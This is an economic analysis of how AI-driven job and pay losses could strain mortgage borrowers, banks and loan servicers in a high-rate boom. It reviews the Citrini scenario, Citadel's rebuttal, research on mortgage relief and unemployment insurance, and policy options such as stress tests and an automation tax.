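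In the badly hit city from the earlier calculation, an extra 3.6 per cent of mortgage debt falls behind. If half of those loans ended in foreclosure, the city would have about one extra foreclosure for every 55 mortgages. This would hurt the closest neighbours but would be unlikely to cause a crash in house prices by itself. A shortage of buyers is a greater threat to prices there, because the people who might have bought the homes work for the same kinds of employers as those who lost them.

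### What lenders can absorb

Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. It loses $2 on bad loans. If it has to keep capital at 8 per cent of its loans, the remaining $6 can support only $75 of lending, so it must raise new capital or cut its lending by almost a quarter. A bank that started with $13 of capital could take the same loss without having to cut its lending.

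Many banks were in the first position in 2008. Ivashina and Scharfstein found that new loans to large companies fell by 47 per cent in the last three months of that year compared with the previous three. Chodorow-Reich (2014) followed companies that had borrowed from healthier and weaker banks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The weaker banks' customers found it harder to borrow and cut more jobs. Among small and medium-sized firms, the loss of credit accounted for between a third and a half of the fall in employment in the year after the collapse.

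Large American banks now have much more capital than they did in early 2009, when their highest-quality capital was about 5.5 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. It was 13.4 per cent before the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test. The test assumed that unemployment would rise to 10 per cent and house prices would fall by a third. It projected that the 22 banks would lose about $550 billion, but that their capital would not fall below 11.6 per cent.

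This is reassuring about a slump in which interest rates fall, because the test also assumed that short-term rates would drop almost to zero. It is less reassuring about an AI boom with high rates. First Republic, a Californian bank known for large mortgages to wealthy customers, failed in 2023 although almost all of them were paying on time. Its loans at low fixed rates had lost value as market rates rose, and depositors withdrew their money. A bank in that position can absorb fewer defaults.

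The federal government backs roughly two-thirds of American mortgage debt, mainly through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, an agency that guarantees securities made from government-insured loans. If borrowers default on these loans, investors still get paid. In 2007, about a fifth of mortgage debt was in securities with no such backing, and investors stopped buying them when they could no longer judge their value. Fannie and Freddie needed about $190 billion from taxpayers after 2008, but they have since rebuilt more than $150 billion in capital.

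The guarantees cover a smaller share of the mortgages at risk from AI than of mortgages nationally. Fannie and Freddie can't buy mortgages above a set size, and banks keep many of the larger loans. A senior analyst in San Francisco is more likely to have one of these larger loans than a claims processor in Ohio is.

Companies that are not banks have taken over much of the work of collecting mortgage payments. They handled 4 per cent of mortgage balances in 2008 and 54 per cent in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators. These companies often have to pay investors even when borrowers haven't paid. A company that handles $100 billion of mortgages might earn 0.25 per cent of that a year, or $250 million. If borrowers with $5 billion of loans stop paying, the company has to cover about $30 million a month. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac limit this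 duty to four months, but Ginnie Mae does not.

When millions of borrowers paused their payments in 2020, falling interest rates rescued many of these mortgage companies, because a rush to refinance brought in fees and cash. They couldn't count on that while rates stayed high. If one failed, its borrowers would still owe their mortgages, but those who needed to pause payments might find nobody able to arrange it.

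Private credit funds pose less direct danger to households because they lend mostly to companies. Investors usually can't withdraw their money for years, so the funds don't face the kind of run that destroyed First Republic. But some of the funds' money comes from life insurers, so defaults by software companies could reduce the savings behind people's pensions.

### Why companies might automate too much

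Lost wages can reduce spending even if nobody defaults. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might automate more than is good for their own profits, even though they know that their customers need incomes.

Suppose ten companies sell the same product. Each can replace a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $40,000, saving $10,000. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and so loses $35,000, half of which would have been spent on the industry's products. The industry loses $17,500 in sales, but the company that made the cut bears only a tenth of that, or $1,750, so it gains $8,250. If all ten companies do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $17,500 in sales, leaving it $7,500 worse off. No company can avoid a loss by keeping its worker, because the other nine companies' layoffs would still reduce its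 sales.

In symbols, a company automates a task if:

*s* > *ℓ* ÷ *N*

Here *s* is the saving, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales and *N* is the number of companies. The owners as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*.

If the AI costs $15,000 instead, the saving is $35,000 and the owners gain even when everyone automates. They can still automate too much if each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A company acting alone keeps automating until integrating the next task costs an extra $33,250, but the industry's total profit would be highest if everyone stopped at $17,500. Under the paper's assumption that this cost rises steadily, companies automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximize their total profit.

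The basic model has one industry, identical companies and a single decision about how much to automate. Wages are fixed, AI produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The paper then changes several of these assumptions:

| Change | Effect on excess automation |
|---|---|
| A single company controls the industry | Disappears, because it bears the whole loss of sales |
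| Displaced workers recover all their pay | Disappears |
| Displaced workers find better-paid jobs | Reverses, so companies automate too little |
| Wages fall as companies automate | Shrinks, but remains while automation is still worthwhile |
| Owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products | Shrinks |
| AI produces more than the worker did | Grows, as companies compete for each other's customers |
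| New companies can enter | Remains, and may grow |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. But in such a model, the $40,000 that a company pays for AI would also become income for engineers, chipmakers and power companies, who would spend some of it.

The model doesn't include a downward spiral either, because companies always sell everything they make at whatever price customers can afford. Weaker spending therefore lowers prices and profits but causes no further layoffs. The model also has no debt, interest rates or central bank. The paper gives a good reason to expect too much automation in industries with many competitors, but it can't be used to judge whether a recession would follow.

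If the trap were already operating on a large scale, profits should be falling during mass layoffs. The paper acknowledges that displacement has not reached that scale. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Bank of America analysts who found in February that profits were growing at the expense of wages.

### A crisis imagined from 2028

The scenario that CitriniResearch published in February 2026, written as a memo dated June 2028, adds debt to this story. The research firm said it was not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed that week's fall in share prices to it.

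In the memo, AI agents become good enough at programming that companies can build their own software or demand large discounts from suppliers. Layoffs in 2026 raise profits, and companies spend the savings on more AI. Software firms that charge per user lose revenue when their customers cut staff, so they cut staff too. By early 2027, AI agents also shop for people, finding the cheapest insurance, deliveries and flights and avoiding card fees. This ruins businesses that relied on customers not bothering to compare prices.

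Displaced office workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay for the people already doing them. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Because the best-paid tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, a fairly small number of layoffs among them does a lot of economic damage. The economy enters recession in the second quarter of 2027.

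In this scenario, financial trouble starts with companies. Software firms owned by private equity default on loans from private credit funds, including a $5 billion loan to the customer-service company Zendesk. Regulators make the life insurers that funded such loans hold more capital, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, shares have fallen 38 per cent, and workers' share of GDP has dropped from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent.

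The mortgage crisis has not yet happened when the memo ends. House prices are down 11 per cent over the year in San Francisco, 9 per cent in Seattle and 8 per cent in Austin. Missed payments are rising in those cities but are still well below 2008 levels nationally. The borrowers in trouble have credit scores of 780 and made down payments of 20 per cent. They keep paying for a while by drawing on home-equity lines, retirement accounts and credit cards. The memo argues that, unlike in 2008, "the loans were good on day one" and the borrowers' incomes changed afterwards.

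That claim is sound, because a credit score records how reliably someone has paid in the past and can't predict whether they will keep their job. Suppose the product manager bought an $800,000 house with a $640,000 mortgage at 6 per cent. The payment is about $3,840 a month, more than the $3,750 that driving for Uber brings in before tax. Without savings or a second income, even a borrower of good character couldn't keep up the payments for long.

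But a default need not cost the lender much. If the house loses 11 per cent of its value, as in the memo's worst city, it is worth $712,000. After selling costs of 6 per cent, the owner can repay the loan and keep about $29,000. Prices would have to fall by about 15 per cent before a sale left the owner short, and by more for anyone who bought years ago. The memo shows how people with excellent credit could lose their homes, but house prices in its scenario do not fall far enough for mortgage losses to cause a banking crisis. That would take the larger fall that the memo presents as the next risk.

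The memo also calls this type of mortgage crisis unprecedented, since earlier ones came from reckless lending, rising interest rates or the collapse of a local industry. But Houston in the 1980s seems a close precedent, because many borrowers there had sound loans until the oil jobs disappeared. The same thing might happen in many cities at once, which would be new.

Interest rates fall in the memo's scenario, with the ten-year government bond yield dropping from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent. If mortgage rates fell by one point, a borrower who still had a job could refinance $400,000 from 6 to 5 per cent and save about $250 a month. The product manager probably couldn't refinance. In 2026, however, the Federal Reserve was raising rates. A household that lost income then would get no help from falling rates, but the economy would also not have the collapse in spending that causes most of the damage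 in the memo.

### Citadel's rebuttal

Two days after the memo appeared, Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. The reply disputes the memo's economics but doesn't discuss mortgages or private credit. Van Geelen, the founder of Citrini, then responded on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. He gave the scenario a 10 to 15 per cent chance and said his central forecast was closer to his critics' views, according to StationLM's transcript, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

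**How fast companies adopt AI.** Citadel argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. It noted that daily use of AI at work was stable and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year. Van Geelen replied that those postings include the engineers who build AI, and that existing users can give AI far more work without the number of users changing. He compared AI to spellcheck, which arrived inside programs that people already had. He is right that the number of daily users is a poor measure, because it counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who delegates a whole day's work. But Citadel has been right about the pace of job losses so far, since unemployment was lower in November than in February.

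Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, sounds more worried than its strategist. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he described going home "fairly depressed" after seeing what AI could do inside his investment firm.

**Whether computing costs would slow automation.** Citadel argued that if companies tried to automate most office work at once, computing would become so expensive that people would be cheaper for some tasks. The rise in memory prices shows that shortages are real. But in the memo, an AI agent does the product manager's $180,000 job for $200 a month, so its price could rise 75-fold before the person was cheaper. Shortages would slow automation mainly by limiting the amount of computing available to companies, and they would ease as more data centres opened. They make a collapse over three years less likely, but they don't rule out one over ten years.

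**Whether output can grow while spending collapses.** The memo describes "ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy. Citadel answered that this breaks the rules of accounting:

Output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If output rises while consumption falls, another term on the right side of the formula must rise. This contradicts the idea of ghost GDP, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. A recession, in which output also falls, is still possible, and in the memo GDP is shrinking by mid-2027. The formula also doesn't show who receives the income. A worker can default on a mortgage in a year when GDP, profits and investment all rise.

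In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI moves to $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million to profit. If workers spend 95 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 60 cents, total spending falls by $10.5 million, not $30 million. New investment could fill the gap, as Citadel expects, and lower interest rates would encourage it. The memo's objection is that rate cuts can't make human skills scarce again. This is true of wages, but rate cuts can still support spending and reduce some borrowers' payments. These effects would limit the spiral, though they may work too slowly for a family with a mortgage payment due next month.

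**Whether cheaper goods make up for lower pay.** Citadel and *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) both argue that AI will lower prices, so people's income will buy more. This is much less comforting for people in debt. Suppose the couple's pay and the price of their necessities both fell by 20 per cent. Their pay would buy as many necessities as before, but they would still owe $2,100 a month on their loans. After paying for both, they would have $300 left instead of $900.

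History also suggests that workers can wait a long time for their share of the gains from growth. Lichtenberg's article on the dispute describes the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. A modern version would not make total spending collapse, but it could leave many borrowers short of money for years.

**Whether private credit would spread the losses.** Van Geelen largely conceded that private credit funds would cause little contagion, because their investors can't withdraw quickly. He thinks the main added risk is a change to the rules for life insurers.

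Citadel therefore argues more convincingly against an economy-wide collapse than against hardship for borrowers, which it barely addresses. Its near-term forecast was also closer to what followed. A week before the rebuttal, Flight (2026) had warned in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, lower immigration and tariffs could push inflation up. Inflation did rise, but much of the increase came from the war in Iran, which had not begun when Flight wrote.

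### If AI shares fall

Trouble could also start outside household debt and spread through share prices. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Another fall on 4 December left it slightly lower still, Xinhua reported.

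Suppose American households own $50 trillion of shares, directly and through pension funds, and those shares lose 12 per cent of their value. If households cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending falls by $180 billion, or a little over half a per cent of GDP. A 38 per cent fall in shares, as in Citrini's scenario, would reduce spending by $570 billion. The rich would make most of these cuts because they own most of the shares, and they seldom miss a loan payment. Borrowers would suffer mainly if the shops, restaurants and builders that serve the rich laid off staff.

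Investment would probably fall at the same time, because lower share prices and nervous lenders make it harder to pay for data centres. If the five largest investors cut their planned spending of nearly $1 trillion by half, and half of the cancelled orders were for imported equipment, American companies would lose about $250 billion of sales. Together with the larger fall in consumption, this comes to about 2.5 per cent of GDP, before counting any further job losses. That would be a serious recession, and it would also hit the banks, bond investors and private credit funds that lent to AI firms, just as more households were falling behind on their debts.

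Such a slump would normally bring interest rates down, because AI firms would need less capital, investors would move money into government bonds, and the central bank would want to support spending. After the dot-com crash, the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001, and many homeowners refinanced.

Interest rates don't always fall when share prices do, though. In 2022 American shares fell by about a quarter while the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by more than four percentage points, because inflation was its main concern. Reuters attributed the November 2026 sell-off partly to doubts about how AI firms would finance their spending and what it would earn, which points towards lower rates. But as in 2022, inflation was still high, and investors expect another rate increase in December. So far, households have lost money on their shares without getting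 lower rates on their loans.

A larger crash would probably end the combination of high interest rates and rapid investment. Card and home-equity rates would soon fall, although lenders might charge riskier customers a wider margin or refuse them. The crash would not undo the automation already in place. The insurer's software would still settle claims after the data-centre builders had stopped work, and an insurer with falling profits would have even less reason to restore the claims processor's hours.

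## What central banks and governments could do

A central bank sets one short-term interest rate for the whole economy. A rate high enough to restrain data-centre spending makes it harder for families whose pay has fallen to repay their debts, but cutting it to help them adds to inflation, which raises their bills. Governments can direct help to particular borrowers, but many of their programmes are designed for temporary losses of income.

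### One interest rate for two problems

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that shows how a single rate can respond to both inflation and weak demand:

Policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is how far output exceeds what the economy can produce without adding to inflation, so it is negative in a slump. The formula gives a rate of about 5.6 per cent if the neutral real rate is 1 per cent, inflation is 3.7 per cent, the inflation target is 2 per cent and the output gap is zero. That is well above the Federal Reserve's range of 3.75 to 4 per cent. The formula gives about 3.5 per cent if inflation is instead 2.3 per cent, as officials project for 2027.

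Weak pay lowers the interest rate the formula gives only if it reduces inflation or leaves output below capacity. With inflation at 3.7 per cent, output would have to be about 5 per cent below capacity for the formula to give a rate of 3 per cent, which officials consider neutral. In an AI boom, office workers could lose pay while output is at capacity, and their losses would then not affect the formula's result.

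The neutral rate also depends on what people expect from AI. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates ten years in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual. If the extra growth keeps surprising people, firms' costs and inflation fall, and the central bank should lower its rate by about 0.75 points. If everyone expects the growth, inflation still falls by about as much, but households try to spend some of their future income before companies can produce more. The central bank should then raise its rate by about half a point to persuade them to wait. If it ignores this effect and acts only once it sees overheating, inflation rises instead of falling, and the bank eventually has to raise its rate further.

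Austan Goolsbee, the Chicago Fed's president, first presented these simulations in May. Later that month he warned that an oil shock or other supply disruption would make the problem worse, Reuters reported. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, doubted that expected wealth affects spending enough to matter. In response, the Chicago researchers added households that spend everything they earn. Their conclusions held even when these were 99 per cent of households, because the neutral rate depends on people who can save. The conclusions therefore hold if shareholders expect AI to make them rich, even if ordinary workers don't.

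The Chicago model leaves out household debt and machines that replace workers. In *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) include automation and divide people into workers who spend all their pay and capitalists who save. In their model, firms must train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which raises employment and inflation at first. After a 1 per cent advance in technology, hours worked initially rise by 1.4 per cent if the central bank behaves as it has in the past, but by only 0.6 per cent if it fights inflation aggressively. Under the aggressive policy, inflation also rises by about 0.2 percentage points less, and firms adopt the technology almost as fast. The results are similar when the technology replaces labour.

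High interest rates would therefore do little to save the claims processor's job, and they would take away some of the extra hours the boom gives other workers. Bank lending is consistent with this. From early 2023, large American banks' lending commitments for investment grew about 6 per cent more for firms in industries that supply the AI boom than for other borrowers, even though those firms' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more.

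In Fornaro and Wolf's model, which Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan discuss, the opposite happens. Automation moves income to owners, who spend less of it, so demand and inflation fall and the central bank has reason to cut rates. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also find that a boom ends in a slump if the expected productivity gains never arrive. Their account fits late 2026 better because investment and inflation are both high, but either kind of slump could follow once companies stop building.

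### What a rate cut would do

A one-percentage-point cut in interest rates would save a household with a $60,000 home-equity line and $10,000 of card debt about $58 a month, but it wouldn't change the household's payment on a fixed-rate mortgage. Americans owe about $1.8 trillion on cards and home-equity lines, so the same cut would save them at most $18 billion a year on those debts, or an average of about $11 a month per household.

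If the rate cut added to inflation, the household could lose what it gained from lower interest payments. It spends $3,300 a month on essentials, so an extra 2 per cent rise in prices would cost it $66 a month unless its pay rose too. The saving on its debts would end when the central bank raised rates again, but prices would probably stay higher.

Lower rates would also create jobs, including some in shops and restaurants that displaced office workers might take. But some trades are already short of people. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) quotes Goolsbee on employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, who can't hire heating and cooling technicians because data centres have hired them all. More spending would push up pay in those trades before it did much for former insurance claims handlers.

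Cutting the policy rate could make new mortgages more expensive if investors expected the cut to raise inflation. Suppose investors expect the policy rate to average 4 per cent over ten years. The central bank cuts it to 3 per cent for two years, but investors think the resulting inflation will force it to keep the rate at 4.5 per cent for the next eight. The expected average rises to 4.2 per cent. If mortgage rates rise by the same amount, from 6 to 6.2 per cent, a new $400,000 loan costs $52 more a month.

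The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate by one percentage point between September and December 2024, yet the average 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 6.1 per cent in late September to about 7 per cent in mid-January 2025, according to Freddie Mac's weekly survey. The cuts may not have caused the increase, because investors were also responding to strong growth and the prospect of more government borrowing. A cut is more likely to help homebuyers when inflation is falling and investors expect rates to stay low.

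### Smaller payments or smaller debts

After 2008, American officials argued over whether to reduce struggling homeowners' monthly payments or the amount they owed. In *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, Ganong and Noel (2018) tested each approach separately using the government's Home Affordable Modification Program.

Among borrowers in the programme who owed more than their home was worth, some received only lower payments, while others received the same payment cut for five years and had an average of $67,000 of debt forgiven. Mortgage companies chose between the two partly by a government formula that estimated which was better for investors. Borrowers just on either side of the formula's cutoff were otherwise similar, but those on one side were 41 percentage points more likely to get forgiveness and had about $30,000 more debt forgiven on average. They defaulted just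 as often as those on the other side. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it avoided. In a separate comparison, $67,000 of forgiveness raised spending by only about $200 a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Ganong and Noel tested the effect of lower payments by comparing borrowers just either side of the programme's eligibility cutoff. Those who narrowly failed to qualify often got a private deal from their lender, which cut their payments by 18 percentage points more than the programme did. Lenders achieved much of this by giving borrowers more years to repay, so the total value of what they owed hardly changed. Their default rate was six percentage points lower than the 32 per cent among borrowers who narrowly qualified. Each 1 per cent cut in payments therefore reduced defaults by about 1 per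 cent.

Ganong and Noel estimate that better-designed mortgage modifications could have prevented 240,000 more defaults at no extra cost. But debt forgiveness may have failed partly because most borrowers still owed slightly more than their home was worth, so they couldn't sell it or borrow against it. Forgiving enough debt for owners to sell might work better, especially for those who could no longer afford the house at all.

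Extending a loan's term also costs lenders more when interest rates are high. Suppose the couple's $300,000 mortgage has a 4 per cent interest rate and about 27 years left. Spreading it over 40 years lowers the monthly payment from $1,500 to $1,254. If the rate on new mortgages is 6 per cent, the extension reduces the loan's value by about $14,000, because the lender has to wait longer for money it could lend at the higher rate. If the rate on new mortgages were also 4 per cent, the lender would lose nothing.

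### The payment pauses of 2020–2021

In March 2020 Congress gave borrowers with federally backed mortgages the right to pause payments for up to a year if the pandemic had caused them hardship. They didn't have to prove the hardship, and many were later allowed to extend the pause to as long as 18 months. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association, about 4.3 million homeowners, or 8.6 per cent of those with mortgages, had paused their payments at the peak in June 2020. By the end of 2021 the share had fallen to 1.4 per cent.

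*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) followed a representative sample of borrowers through their credit records. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million people entered forbearance on mortgages, student loans and other debts, and they skipped $86 billion of payments. The relief mostly went to people who would otherwise have been in financial trouble. Roughly a third of those in forbearance kept making full payments, which suggests they wanted the pause as insurance.

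Help also depended on which company collected the payments. Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *Intermediation Frictions in Debt Relief* that small companies, and non-banks with little cash, arranged fewer payment pauses, and that more of their customers missed payments without an agreement. Borrowers had no say in which company collected their payments, because lenders can transfer a loan to another company without asking the borrower.

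Most mortgage payment pauses ended well. Among borrowers whose pauses had ended by late 2021, about three in ten moved their missed payments to the end of the loan, a fifth had kept paying throughout, and about one in seven had their loan terms changed, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association. But about one in six still had missed payments and no plan for making them up.

These borrowers were lucky that conditions improved. Unemployment fell from 14.8 per cent in April 2020 to 3.9 per cent at the end of 2021, house prices rose by about 30 per cent over those two years, and mortgage rates fell below 3 per cent. The government also sent most households cash. Someone who pauses a mortgage because software has taken over their work may have none of these advantages. In 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still allow pauses of up to a year, but the automatic right to a pause that Congress created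 has expired.

### Replacing lost pay

Unemployment benefits can help homeowners who lose their jobs keep up their mortgage payments without any change to the loan. American states set very different maximum benefits and change them at different times. In *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer*, Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018) use these differences to test whether missed mortgage payments rise less after layoffs when benefits are higher. They find that higher benefits prevented defaults, even among owners with negative equity. They estimate that the benefit extensions of the Great Recession, which let some people collect for up to 99 weeks, prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. Generous benefits also protected house prices from the effects of layoffs.

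Unemployment benefits usually last 26 weeks or less. States automatically add more weeks only when unemployment is high, typically above 6.5 per cent and rising, or when the share of insured workers claiming benefits meets a similar test. In a boom with 4 per cent unemployment, an occupation could shrink without triggering the extension. The system also does little for the couple, because the claims processor still has a job, but with fewer hours. Some states top up the pay of workers whose hours are cut through work-sharing schemes, but the employer has to apply, and the schemes are meant for temporary slowdowns.

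Wage insurance tops up the pay of people whose new job pays less than their old one. The United States had a small version for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years. Congress let the wider programme it belonged to lapse for new groups of workers in 2022. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer needed probably covered the cost of the insurance.

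Cash transfers can reach people whom other schemes miss, but universal ones are expensive. Paying every American adult $500 a month would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. If the government borrowed that money during an investment boom, it would compete with AI firms and homebuyers for savings and push up interest rates. Transfers funded by taxes on high profits would add less to demand. Paying only people who had lost income would be much cheaper, though officials would have to identify those people quickly.

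### If the old income never returns

The couple are $910 short every month. The table shows how much of that gap each measure would close, assuming that forgiveness leaves the mortgage's interest rate and end date unchanged.

| Measure | Monthly relief | Cost | Main objection | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the mortgage for six months | $1,500 | The lender waits for $9,000 | The couple still owe it afterwards | Available on many loans |
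| Spread the mortgage over 40 years | $246 | About $14,000 to the lender if market rates are 6% | Too small for a large pay cut | Available on many loans |
| Forgive $100,000 of the mortgage | $500 | $100,000 | Expensive, and unfair to people who keep paying | Rare |
| Wage insurance for half the lost pay, for two years | $700 | $16,800 | May subsidise employers who pay badly | Proposed; the old trade scheme is closed to new groups |
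| Cash transfer that closes the gap | $910 | $10,920 a year | Hard to target, and inflationary if everyone gets it | No general scheme |
| Help with selling the home | $1,500 minus new rent | Up to about $20,000 in selling costs | The couple still need somewhere cheap to live | Limited help with moving and with sales at a loss |

The usual changes to a loan can't close the couple's shortfall. If the lender spread the mortgage over 40 years and cut the interest rate to 2 per cent, they would still be $318 short. If it then forgave a third of the debt, they would still be $16 short. The standard modification at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aims to cut payments by 20 per cent, which would save them $300.

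Wage insurance and a 40-year term together would free $946 a month, just enough to close the gap. The old trade scheme would not have covered someone who kept the same job on shorter hours, so the couple would need a broader version. The insurance payments would also end after two years, and the couple would then be more than $600 a month short again unless one of them had found better-paid work.

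A payment pause gives only temporary relief. A longer loan term lowers payments for the life of the loan, but that is enough only for borrowers with a fairly small shortfall. Others eventually need a new source of income or a cheaper home. Lenders could offer a short pause and review the borrower's prospects after three months, while there are still savings and equity to protect. Some borrowers would then sell homes they could have kept, because neither they nor the lender can be sure which jobs will return.

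### Preparing before jobs disappear

Regulators could test whether banks are ready for job losses caused by AI. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test specifies a national unemployment rate, but not which occupations lose work. A more relevant test would keep interest rates high, concentrate job losses among well-paid office workers and lower house prices most in the cities where those workers live. Hurlin and Pérignon have shown that such a test is possible for mortgages. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, though it was mainly concerned with shocks to financial markets.

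Nobody knows how many job losses an automation stress test should assume, and banks rarely update a borrower's occupation after making a loan. Even so, a rough test could show a bank that many of its safest-looking customers work for the same few employers. The test would be less useful if it covered only banks, because non-bank companies collect the payments on more than half of American mortgage debt.

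Rules on new loans could help new borrowers withstand a pay cut. American lenders must already check that borrowers can afford a mortgage on their current income. Britain limits the share of new mortgages above 4.5 times income to about 15 per cent, and Canadian banks generally test whether a new borrower could pay an interest rate two points higher. None of these rules requires lenders to check whether a borrower could cope with less pay. If lenders had required the couple to survive a 20 per cent pay cut without drawing on savings, their mortgage payment could have been at most $1,000, and they could have borrowed about $200,000 instead of $300,000. Such a rule would shut out many buyers who never lose income, and lenders might reject applicants because of their occupation. It would also not apply to the $13.4 trillion of mortgages that Americans already owe.

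Electricity tariffs can stop households from paying for power lines that data centres no longer need. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio, a large utility. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. Later that year Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments, which start in 2027 and also cover part of the cost of power stations.

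Suppose a utility spends $20 million a year on equipment for a data centre that uses only half the power it reserved. If the data centre pays only for what it uses, the utility's 500,000 other customers have to cover $10 million, or $20 each. If it has to pay for at least 85 per cent of what it reserved, they cover $3 million, or $6 each. But a minimum charge doesn't stop data centres from pushing up the market price of power. A state with such a charge may also lose a data centre, and the tax revenue it brings, to a state with easier terms.

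A tax on automation would target job losses directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set it equal to the sales that each layoff costs a company's competitors. In the earlier example of ten companies, where each layoff costs the industry $17,500 in sales, the tax would be $15,750. A company that gained $8,250 by replacing a worker would then keep the worker, while one that gained $33,250 by using much cheaper AI would still automate. If the AI also produced more than the worker did, the tax would have to be higher. The tax remains a proposal, and it would be hard to set because a government would need to know how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover and where they would have spent the rest. Companies could also avoid the tax by moving the work abroad.
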